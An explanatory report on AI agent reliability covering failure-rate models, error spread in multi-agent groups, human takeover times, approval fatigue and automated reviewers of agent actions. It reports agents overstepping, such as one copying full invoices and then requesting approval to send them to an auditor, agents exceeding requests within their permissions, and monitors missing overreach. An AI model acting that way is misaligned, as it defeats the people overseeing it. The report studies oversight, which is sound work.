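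Reporting safety separately solves only part of the problem, because the safety score is itself a crudely weighted average. A high-grade violation counts as four low-grade ones, but deleting a company's database is far worse than four small refund errors. To know how bad the failures get, a company has to look at the worst violations individually.

### Why long tasks fail more often

Neither benchmark isolates the effect of a task's length. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of it, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task. The minutes are those a human expert would need, however long the agent takes. Statisticians call this a constant hazard rate, where "hazard" means only the chance of failing at a given moment. In Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the probability of success falls exponentially:

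*P(success) = 0.5^(t/h)*

Here *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a half-life of two hours completes 25% of four-hour tasks and about 6% of eight-hour tasks. To succeed 80% of the time, it must be given tasks no longer than 39 minutes. The limit is under two minutes for 99% success and about ten seconds for 99.9%. The formula would follow if a task were a series of steps, each with its own chance of failure, and the whole task failed if any step did.

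Ord tested the formula on data from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks agents can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured in human working time, that the agent is expected to complete half the time. Ord's formula fitted the data about as well as METR's own curve, which has one more adjustable number. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) also reports that AI models perform close to what the formula predicts on mathematical programming puzzles, although one good insight can often replace a long chain of steps in these puzzles.

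Ord's model fits less well at higher success rates. It predicts an 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% horizon, but METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found it was only a sixth to a quarter as long. METR later estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at about 25 minutes, compared with the 44 minutes Ord's model predicts. Agents fail more of the short tasks and complete more of the long ones than the model implies.

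In 2026 Ord concluded from later analyses that an agent's failure rate probably declines as a task goes on. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that plotting success rate against task length cannot establish this, because tasks also differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten hours on easy tasks and 15 minutes on hard ones, and half the tasks of every length are easy. It completes about 50% of one-hour tasks and 44% of two-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant failure rate, it would complete only 25% of the two-hour tasks. The failure rate therefore seems to fall as a task goes on, even though it is constant within every task. METR's data contain such differences in difficulty. On tasks of around two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

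Repeated attempts provide a better test. If each task has its own constant failure rate, and long tasks have the same mix of easy and hard as short ones, four attempts at a one-hour task carry the same risk of at least one failure as one attempt at a four-hour task. The task length at which all four attempts succeed half the time should then be four times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which it was only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. This suggests the opposite of Ord's later conclusion. Either agents fail at a higher rate as they get further into a task, or the steps of longer tasks are harder.

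Zhao's own experiments support the second explanation, at least in a simple setting. Two openly available models worked through chains of small steps that a program could check. When Zhao doubled the number of steps, the models did worse even on the opening steps that the short and long versions shared. Longer lists in the prompt appeared to be the largest single reason. If this also holds for realistic work, predicting an agent's success on a long job from its success on short jobs made of similar steps will give an estimate that is too high.

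Ord's formula therefore works as a rough guide near the middle of the curve, where doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The ten-second limit for 99.9% success is much less reliable. METR does not publish even a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

METR also has few tasks long enough to measure the most capable agents reliably. Its original study found that the 50% and 80% time horizons both doubled about every seven months. In May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. After an expansion earlier that year, it had 228 tasks, of which 31 were at least eight hours long (METR, 2026). It had timed people on only five of those 31.

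An agent with a longer horizon fails less often on tasks of a fixed length. But if its half-life doubles and users respond by giving it jobs twice as long, Ord's formula predicts that the same share of jobs will fail, and each failed job will be twice as long.

### Erratic and systematic errors

Which safeguards work depends on whether an agent repeats its errors. If its mistakes vary between attempts, a company can catch many of them by running a task three times and comparing the answers before acting. This check misses any mistake the agent makes every time, and a thousand copies of the agent will all make that mistake too.

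In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave models each question many times, usually at least 30, and divided the error into *bias*, the part that repeats, and *variance*, the part that changes from one attempt to the next. A model that wrongly picks answer B every time has only bias, while one whose answers keep changing has mostly variance. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on exam questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety.

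The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, which could explain the pattern, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were more erratic but about as accurate.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more systematic than those of smaller models on easy questions. On the hardest questions they were more erratic, though this trend was noisy. Erratic errors can become less frequent even as they make up a larger share of all errors. For example, if the overall error rate falls from 40% to 10% while the erratic share rises from half to four fifths, the rate of erratic errors falls from 20% to 8%.

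Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their results give this some support, but newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, and the test tasks had a clear target.

METR's data seem to point the other way. According to a count that Zhao cites, repeated attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, whereas about 60% would be expected if the attempts were independent. Much of the conflict arises because the researchers counted different things. If an agent fails a programming task six times with six different bugs, it has failed consistently by METR's scoring but erratically by Hägele and colleagues' scoring. A company that compared the six programs would see that something was wrong, but it would still not have a working program.

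Rabanser and colleagues prefer consistent failures because developers can find and fix them, or keep the agent away from those tasks. That is a good reason once someone knows about the failure, but until then, a consistent failure is more dangerous than an inconsistent one if the agent runs in many copies.

### Can stronger models repair their own mistakes?

Stronger models make fewer mistakes on a given task, and some evidence suggests that they also recover better from the mistakes they make. In METR's original study, researchers read 31 failed attempts by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by a later model. The later model was much more likely to change its approach after a mistake instead of repeating an action that had already failed. In an automated analysis of agent records, Kirgis (2025), a member of the Princeton team, reported that agents were nearly twice as likely to succeed when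 they could check a candidate solution. This correlation may arise because tasks with easily checked answers are easier.

An agent has to notice a mistake before it can repair it, and the Princeton results on this are discouraging. One predictability metric, discrimination, is the chance that an agent gives more confidence to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would score 0.5, and the most accurate agent in the tracker scores 0.54, so its stated confidence would be little help in deciding which of its answers a person should check. Recent models estimate their overall success rate better than earlier ones, but on GAIA most are worse at telling which of their answers are wrong.

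However, the metric may be unfair to an agent that corrects its own errors. The researchers ask for the agent's confidence only after it has finished. If it has already fixed every error it noticed, only the errors it missed remain, and it will appear to have poor judgement. A direct test would be to plant errors partway through a task and count how many the agent finds and fixes.

In *New Paper*, a plain account of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that none of this may matter if accuracy becomes high enough. They think autonomous work with high stakes would need accuracy between 99.9% and 99.999%. For the electricity supplier's agent, which makes 1,800 decisions an hour, 99.9% would still mean nearly two errors an hour, while 99.999% would mean about one every 56 hours. In March 2026, the researchers wrote to the US standards agency that no current agent came close to that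 range (Princeton University, *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*).

The researchers also acknowledge that a straight-line projection of their results would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They doubt this projection because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the one before. There is little evidence yet for either forecast. The newest models in the tracker are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, and the researchers had not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8.

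### Simulated customers and real ones

The customer in τ-bench is another program, so a wrong refund loses no real money. This makes the tests cheap and repeatable, but it limits what they can show about harm. Each task also starts afresh, whereas errors accumulate over long sessions in real use, as the Princeton researchers told the standards agency. METR's tasks are also tidier than most paid work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole.

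Each test covers one agent doing one task, so it cannot measure how many people a single fault would reach or how long it would take to stop. The tests also leave out the organisation around the agent, which could make real harm smaller or larger. At an airline, for example, staff might catch a wrong refund, or another department might misread a correct one. The tests do not check whether an organisation's instructions are right either, so the electricity supplier's agent would probably have done well on all four groups of metrics.

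## Experiments on how errors spread between AI agents

When several agents share a job, each works partly from what the others have written, so one agent may catch another's error or build on it. Tests of a single agent cannot show which will happen. Researchers have studied this mainly in small groups of agents, either by counting failures or by planting an error and tracking whether it spreads.

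### Four ways to connect agents

Suppose the electricity supplier assigns each overdue account to several agents instead of one. In an *independent* arrangement, three agents study the account without seeing each other's work, so one agent's error cannot mislead the other two. A program then combines their answers. If each agent independently errs 20% of the time and the program takes a majority vote, the result is wrong about 10% of the time. If the program just joins the three answers, the result includes every error.

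In a *centralised* arrangement, a coordinating agent hands out parts of the job to worker agents, reads the results and decides what to keep. It can catch a worker's error, but it passes its own errors on to every worker. In a *decentralised* arrangement, the agents read and criticise each other's answers over several rounds, which gives them more chances to catch an error but also more chances to adopt it.

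In a *chain*, one agent reads the customer's file, a second summarises it, a third decides and a fourth issues the order. If the first agent overlooks the ventilator, the others will miss it too unless they go back to the file. Each agent can also introduce errors. If each does so in 2% of accounts and nobody corrects the errors, about 8% of accounts end up wrong.

### Two measures of amplification

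In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with independent, centralised, decentralised and hybrid groups. In the hybrid groups, agents answer to a coordinator but can also talk to each other. The researchers ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, which covered web research, financial analysis, office tasks, software repair, command-line work and crafting objects in Minecraft. Anthropic retired one of the models before the last two benchmarks, which left 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement. Every arrangement had the same tools and total token budget.

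The study's best-known figures are that independent groups amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised groups 4.4 times. These figures measure *trace-level* amplification, an estimate of how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the agents' logs. *Task-level* amplification compares how often the work fails:

*task-level amplification = share of tasks the group fails ÷ share of tasks a single agent fails*

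Kim and colleagues put task-level amplification at about 1.1 to 1.3. Their average success rates imply even less for most arrangements:

| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Task-level amplification | Trace-level amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |

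To estimate how many households a group of agents would wrongly disconnect, the supplier needs the task-level figure. Multiplying its error rate by the trace-level figure of 17 would be a mistake. The trace-level figure is at best a sign of wasted effort, and even that is hard to support, because independent groups took only 58% more turns than a single agent and the researchers recorded no coordination failures in them. Once the researchers controlled for other features of each arrangement, trace-level amplification had no detectable effect on success.

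The task-level figure has a different weakness. A single agent already failed 53% of the tasks, so no group could have failed more than 1.9 times as often. If a single agent failed only one task in a thousand, a group could increase the failure rate by a much larger factor. The independent groups were also an extreme case, because the program that combined their answers did not compare the answers or take a vote.

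### When a coordinator helps

The results varied widely between tasks. On financial analysis, centralised groups completed 63% of tasks and single agents 35%, so the coordinator cut the failure rate by more than two fifths. The failure rate rose by two thirds on Minecraft crafting, where centralised groups completed 28% of tasks and single agents 57%. A financial question can be split between agents, with one studying the news, another the company's filings and a third its operations, whereas crafting is a short sequence of dependent steps. In one crafting example, a group assigned one agent to look up a recipe and another to check an inventory that all of them could already see.

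A coordinator's checks reduced some kinds of error. The rate at which agents overlooked something they had already established fell from between 16% and 25% without coordination to 8% under a coordinator. Across the arrangements with some form of checking, factual errors fell by 23% on average, and by 31% on financial analysis, where figures are easy to verify. Independent groups made about 5% more factual errors than single agents.

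Yet centralised groups completed no more tasks overall, probably because checking used up the budget. They took nearly four times as many turns as a single agent with the same token allowance. A company willing to pay for more tokens might get better results. Adding more connections between agents is less promising. Misread messages and conflicting assignments occurred at a rate of 12.4% in hybrid groups, compared with 1.8% in centralised ones, which supports Perrow's complaint that extra protection adds complexity.

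Kim and colleagues also conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent completes about 45% of tasks. If so, groups will offer less protection as models improve. Their evidence is weaker than they suggest. Their strictest statistical test supported the finding that tasks on which a single agent does well are also easier for groups, but it did not support the shrinking benefit of extra agents. In a later check on web research, the best group beat the single agent with all three newer models, by 3 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and 14 for each of two Gemini models. GPT-5.2 had the highest single-agent score, so its smaller gain is consistent with a shrinking benefit.

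### Following a planted error

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) traced the route an error took between agents, which success rates do not show. They used groups of three or four agents, built with six common software frameworks, and gave one agent in each group standing instructions that included a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. They then measured the share of agents whose output repeated the notice or relied on it, leaving out any agent that rejected it.

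In five of the six frameworks, every agent adopted the error. In the sixth, a chain, 89% of agents did. The error moved down chains one agent at a time, but it reached all the agents within three steps in groups where every agent read everything. Adding a reviewer did not reliably stop the error from spreading.

The researchers describe the spread with a model borrowed from the study of epidemics. If an agent reads *k* colleagues who hold the error, and each has a chance β of passing it on in a given round, then:

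*P(the agent adopts the error) = 1 − (1 − β)^k*

For five agents that all read each other, the best estimate of β, the chance that one mistaken agent passes its error to another, was 0.37. At that rate, three mistaken agents would pass the error to a fourth 75% of the time. This calculation treats the three as separate influences even if they all copied the error from the same place. The estimate came from a test with a random codeword, so it describes how text gets copied more than how a false claim persuades.

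The model also includes a warning rule that a new error should grow if β × ρ is greater than δ, the rate at which agents drop the error. The number ρ is the largest eigenvalue of the table of who reads whom, and it rises as agents read more of each other's work. It is 4 for five agents who all read each other and 2 for a coordinator with four workers. For a one-way chain it is 0, so by this rule an error in a chain never grows. But in the researchers' test, the codeword reached 92% of the agents in a chain. The rule missed this because it detects errors that circulate and reinforce themselves, and an error can reach the end of a chain without circulating.

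An error planted in the coordinator also reached the whole group, while one planted in a worker had an infection rate of only 10% in one framework and 16% in another. A coordinator can therefore filter its workers' mistakes and still spread its own faster than any other agent, so it is the first place to add an outside check.

Planted errors differ from natural ones in ways that affect these numbers. The outdated notice sat in an agent's instructions, which agents are trained to follow. When Xie and colleagues inserted plainly false claims into ordinary messages instead, the claims reached the final output in at most about 12% of runs in almost every setting, though in one it was 47%. Claims presented as company policy reached it much more often. The near-total spread is therefore better evidence about mistakes in trusted instructions, like the supplier's missing exception, than about ordinary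 mistakes. Because the error was planted, the experiment also doesn't measure how often errors arise, so it helps estimate the propagation probability but not P(failure).

Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to correct with time. They measured how much affected work had built up before someone intervened. It rose from 1 round to 3.9 when the intervention moved from the second step to the sixth. This increase would happen even if late corrections were easy, but it does show how much more work is affected when an error takes longer to stop.

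### Checking messages on the way

As a remedy, Xie and colleagues tested software that sits between the agents. It splits each message into individual claims and compares them with a record of confirmed ones. It lets supported claims through and sends contradicted ones back for correction. It labels uncertain claims or, in the stricter settings, checks them against outside evidence.

The setting that used the fewest tokens kept the planted error out of the final result in 89% of runs, and the strictest setting did so in 94%. Asking each agent to review its own message kept the error out in 32%. The strictest setting used about 58,000 tokens for each usable result, compared with 21,000 for the lowest-token setting and 13,000 for self-review. These runs included both plain and disguised false claims. The researchers built the knowledge base that supplied the outside evidence, so the checks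 may work less well where nobody has compiled the answers.

When the researchers let the software look for errors but not block or reverse them, only 3% of results were free of the error, about the same as with no protection. A rival tool that judged whole messages blocked too much. It kept the error out of 79% of results, but only 11% of its runs produced a usable result without the error.

### Predicting where errors will spread

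Checking every message takes a lot of resources, so it would help to know which agents pass errors on. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether measurements of individual agents can predict how a whole group responds. The experiments used three openly available Qwen models in six arrangements, mainly on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The agents answered each question once as normal and once with an added error. Another model then scored, from 0 to 1, how much each agent's input and output differed between the two runs.

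These scores measure how strongly each agent responds to an error. An agent with a score of 0.8 turns a change in its input into a change 0.8 times as large in its output. If the next agent scores 0.5, its output changes by 0.4 times the original change. Where several paths lead to the final answer, their contributions add up. The full method uses matrices instead of single numbers, because a factual error at one agent can become a different kind of error at the next.

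The method ranked the test conditions well. The rank correlation between predicted and measured spread, which is 1 for a perfect ordering, averaged 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a regression that went straight from the initial error to the final output. The method was only slightly better than the regression at predicting the size of the change, with an average miss of 0.22 to 0.24 compared with 0.25 to 0.26. It can therefore help a company decide which agent to check first, but cannot supply the probabilities in an expected-loss calculation, because the scores measure changes in content, not the chance of a wrong answer. Yu and colleagues also recommend about 100 measurements for each agent, which a company would probably have to repeat whenever it changed the model.

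The rankings were good enough to guide repairs. The researchers disabled selected agents' functions, which reduced accuracy to about 17%, and then used each repair method to restore one agent's instructions. Their own method brought accuracy back to 31%, almost the 32% of an undamaged group. Giving reference documents to one chosen agent used 55% to 60% as many tokens as giving them to all the agents. Accuracy fell by 2 points on one model, rose by 4 points on another and fell by a wider margin on the third.

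In the study's most useful comparison for judging scale, a factual error given to every agent reduced accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model. The same kind of error given to only one agent reduced it by about 2 to 4 points. A group can suppress an error when most of its members have good information, but it lacks this defence when the error is in something they all share, which can be a model as well as a document.

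### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Using models from different companies may not prevent them from making the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of more than 350 models. On a leaderboard with 71 of them, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

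Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. One explanation is that leading models are becoming alike. Another is that strong models mostly miss questions with unusually tempting wrong answers. Mistakes in the answer key would also raise measured agreement, but would pose no danger in practice.

A model is less useful as a checker when it makes the same mistakes as the models it checks. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct when it had given the same ones. They also simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of the same applicants. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the employers' choices had been unrelated, the figure would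 have been 0.3%. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, but the simulation shows how applying to another employer might not help someone avoid an error the models share.

Errors in forecasts are even more strongly correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The typical range among people is 0.1 to 0.3, though that figure comes from separate research. By the variance formula given earlier, averaging three forecasters with errors this correlated reduces variance about as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones. Some correlation is unavoidable when an event surprises everyone, because two forecasters who both gave it a 10% chance will be wrong by the same amount however differently they reasoned.

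Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show exactly how correlation weakens a check. Suppose two models accept false claims with probabilities *p* and *q*, and their errors have correlation *r*. Then:

*P(both accept a false claim) = pq + r√[p(1 − p)q(1 − q)]*

Suppose the supplier's agent accepts 5% of false claims and the model checking it accepts 10%. Out of 1,000 false claims, the agent would accept 50. The checker would catch 45 of these if its errors were independent of the agent's, but only 29 if the two models' errors had a correlation of 0.25, which is about the average that Gorbett and colleagues found in the answers of 15 openly available models. The checker would still be worth having, but it would miss 21 false claims instead of 5, about four times as many as expected from its accuracy alone.

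Choosing a checker from a different family of models helped surprisingly little. In one test, which read each model's judgement from its internal activity, doing so reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activity, that share rose slightly. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a company would learn more by testing the particular pair than by looking at who made the models. Adding more checkers also has limits, as Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding that a panel of nine leading models provides only about as much independent information as two independent votes.

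They also offer a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. For example, they ask both models whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether it is larger. If both models say yes to both questions, both must have made the same error. After a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, this test exposed 30% to 78% of their shared errors. It misses cases where both models confidently accept the false statement and reject the true one.

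### Larger networks and other people's agents

The groups in these experiments were small. Most had three to five agents, though Kim, Gu and colleagues tested up to nine. They project that a group of ten would need about 157 turns for work that takes a single agent seven turns, which suggests that large networks will be designed differently. Those designs could slow the spread of errors, for example by limiting which agents read each other's output, or make it worse by giving thousands of agents one shared set of instructions.

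How easily an error can be contained will also depend on who owns the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes agents that one organisation governs, agents that several organisations run under agreed rules, and agents that meet on the open internet. It also points to gaps in the evidence on how such systems fail. The experiments on planted errors and coordinators all resemble the single-organisation case, where someone can read every message, overrule any agent and restore its instructions. The electricity supplier could do this with its own agents. If a meter manufacturer's agent sent them a message that left out the exception, the supplier could block the message, but it could not correct that agent or warn other suppliers that had already received the message.

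## Studies of whether people can intervene in time

Even when an organisation can overrule its agents, somebody must do so before the harm spreads. That person has to notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide what to do and act, and then the action has to take effect. At the electricity supplier, noticing took longer than all the other steps together. The best measurements of these steps come from studies of cars that drive themselves part of the time.

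### Taking back the wheel

In a typical experiment, a volunteer sits in a driving simulator and reads, talks on the phone or watches a film while the car drives itself. When the car approaches something it cannot handle, such as roadworks, it sounds an alarm called a takeover request. Takeover time is the time from this request until the driver first deliberately steers or brakes, usually defined as turning the wheel more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way.

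Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) reviewed 100 articles on these handovers in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. They cite an analysis of 520 cases that found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, though the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Data from four vehicle manufacturers give a shorter average of 1.14 seconds, perhaps because those drivers were already watching the road. Within studies, a minority of drivers take far longer than the average, so a car designed around the average would leave them too little time.

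Drivers also need time to complete a safe manoeuvre after they touch the wheel. Researchers recommended sounding the alarm early enough to give drivers, on average, six seconds more than they needed to take over. Drivers may mistake much earlier warnings for false alarms.

These times depend on the alarm that alerts the driver. In everyday driving, people often step in without one, and *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) points out that researchers then have no takeover request from which to measure the response time. An AI agent following faulty instructions, like a car that hasn't detected the roadworks, will not sound an alarm.

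### Watching while nothing happens

Without an alarm, the driver has to keep watching, and people do this badly. *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018) tested drivers who monitored a simulated automated car for hazards. New Atlas reported that their accuracy fell by 7 to 21 percent over 40 minutes. In watching tasks generally, most of the decline comes in the first 15 minutes, according to *Underload on the Road*. Brain recordings in *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving* showed drivers paying less attention after as little as five minutes.

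The evidence is mixed on whether drivers take back control less well the longer a car has been driving itself. In *Long automated driving phase affects take-over performance*, thirty people who watched films took over less well after an hour of automation than after ten minutes. But *Getting back in the loop*, which compared 5, 15, 45 and 60 minutes in 52 people, found no steady decline. The 15-minute group did best overall, and performance changed greatly between the first drive and the second. In *Automation aftereffects*, a test-track study, all 17 drivers switched off the automation when asked, after both short and long periods. An alarm can probably rouse most inattentive drivers, so inattention is most dangerous when there is no alarm.

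### Judging an agent's work

A driver who looks up can usually see the problem, but someone supervising an AI agent may have to read a program or work out where a file came from to find it.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people short programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. On some tasks the agent's code contained a hidden defect but passed the checks supplied with the task. The researchers had warned everyone that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the difference does not prove that slower checking finds more defects.

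Seeing the agent fail obviously may have made people more careful for a short time. They caught half of the hidden defects that came straight after an obvious failure, but only one of eleven when the agent did a task correctly in between. Those eleven cases came from six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

Intervening in time is difficult partly because a harmless-looking request can complete a harmful sequence. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the full invoices into a file and later asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name is ordinary. In the study, eighty volunteers each decided on twelve requests, half of them unsafe. They approved 55% of the unsafe requests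 with an ordinary prompt, 33% with the user's original rules and a full log of earlier steps, and 24% with a display that linked the relevant steps. The difference between the log and the display could be due to chance. The median decision time rose from 16 seconds with the ordinary prompt to 39 with the log and 33 with the display.

People miss errors even when they have plenty of time. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked twelve employees of a technology company whether an agent had answered questions correctly by browsing the web. The employees took nearly four minutes per answer and were right 73% of the time. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy, which was 77%. When they wrongly accepted an answer, they were more confident with the new display than with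 the old one.

The table compares these times with the speed of the supplier's agent, which issues an order every two seconds.

| What the person does | Typical time | Orders issued meanwhile | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the wheel after an alarm | 2.7 seconds | 1 | Liang and colleagues |
| Approves or refuses one action | 16 to 39 seconds | 8 to 19 | Hossain and colleagues |
| Judges a finished web task | Nearly 4 minutes | About 115 | Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues |
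| Finds and repairs a hidden defect | 10.8 minutes | 324 | Dissanayake and colleagues |

In every row, somebody has already asked the person to look, so the times leave out the wait before that request. They also leave out the time a halt command takes to reach a running agent, and they apply only if the person has some way to act. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), the engineer Missy Cummings recalled overseers of driverless cars who could watch but could not intervene to prevent a crash.

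### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that better automation can make its supervisors worse at their job. Engineers automate the routine work and leave a person to handle whatever the machine cannot, but people learn and keep their skills by doing the routine work. When the automation fails, the supervisor is out of practice, has not been following the process closely, and faces one of the hardest cases. Supervisors get less practice when a system is more reliable, so the most reliable systems may need the most investment in training.

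In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, the software engineer Lorin Hochstein (2026) expects outages in which AI agents try several repairs to a failing computer system, make things worse, and only then call a person. That person has to understand both the original fault and everything the agents did. This is a forecast, but each step is plausible.

The experiments partly support Bainbridge. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, self-described advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Catching an agent's mistakes therefore seems to depend on knowing the work rather than on practice at delegating it. However, the study had only seven advanced programmers and six beginners, and it did not test whether delegating erodes skill. In *ParallelPilot* (2026), 16 people used a tool for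 supervising several coding agents at once. They completed more tasks and spent less effort keeping track of the agents, but they felt no more in control, and some felt they knew the code less well.

### Approving by habit

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation instead of looking for evidence oneself. *Approval fatigue* occurs when a system asks for permission so often that people stop reading the requests. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026). That rate does not prove that users are careless, because most requests are harmless and a careful person would approve them too. Testing whether users read the requests requires planting a harmful one and checking whether they approve it.

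Anthropic studied whether 1,053 paid testers would refuse a dangerous command. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not have run even if approved. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests, though testers who saw that many may have differed in other ways. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so professionals might do better. Anthropic was also arguing for a product change that would let software approve most actions.

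That software blocked 89% of the same commands. People refused only 6 of the 116 commands it let through. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the software's, they would have refused about 16. Using both the software and human review would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. A human check added as a second layer of defence may therefore provide almost no extra protection.

Simply adding more approval requests will not solve the problem, because many users have stopped answering them. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) surveyed 16 people, of whom three read the requests carefully and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to stop them from appearing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the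 user had approved actions automatically, and in 31, including some of the same reports, the request did not show what the command would do.

People are more demanding about plans. Claude Code users reject 39% of those the agent proposes before it starts work. This suggests that they read the plans, although they may often reject them because they want something different, not because they have found a mistake.

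### Supervising without matching the machine's speed

People may not need to keep up with an agent to control it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that people should exercise control before an agent acts and after it has finished, not while it is acting. They would do this by setting limits in advance, reviewing samples of the work, or supervising through other software.

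Developers already set limits on their agents. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who restricted their agents beforehand, planned the work with them, watched them live and reviewed the results. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran at most ten steps before a person intervened. These figures show that limits are common, but they don't show whether limits prevent harm. The case for capping the number of actions still relies mainly on calculations of how repeated faults add up.

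Limiting the types of action an agent can take gives weaker protection. Practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that did more than they were asked to do while staying within their permissions. The supplier's agent had permission to disconnect customers, so a list of permitted actions would not have stopped it.

Reviewing samples works well for common errors. If one order in fifty is wrong, a reviewer who checks 150 random orders has a 95% chance of finding at least one bad one, if they recognise every bad order they see. If they recognise only 13.6% of bad orders, as in Anthropic's test, they need to check about 1,100 for the same chance. For a fault that affects one order in 10,000, even a perfect reviewer would need about 30,000 checks. Sampling also comes too late for actions that nobody can undo, unless the supplier holds the orders until the review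 is complete.

Supervision by software has the most direct evidence. OpenAI runs its coding agent, Codex, inside a sandbox, an area of the computer that the agent cannot leave without approval. A second agent reviews its requests to leave but has no view of what happens inside. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions, 720 of which would have needed a person's approval. The reviewing agent approved 713 and refused 7, and only 3 reached a person. In a separate test on artificial examples, it refused 90.3% of actions that went dangerously beyond what the user wanted.

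Results on real mistakes are somewhat worse. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an early version of the company's software missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses examined, the software detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. The supplier's written instructions really did authorise the wrong disconnections, so a program that checks whether each action is authorised would have approved them all.

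Software supervisors also vary in quality. *ReplayRCA* (2026) tested five AI models as live supervisors of other agents. The best prevented about 29 points of damage on the test's scale, after a deduction for needless interruptions. The model most prone to false alarms raised them on 8 of 25 runs that were going well. The two best supervisors also produced the longest reasoning before deciding.

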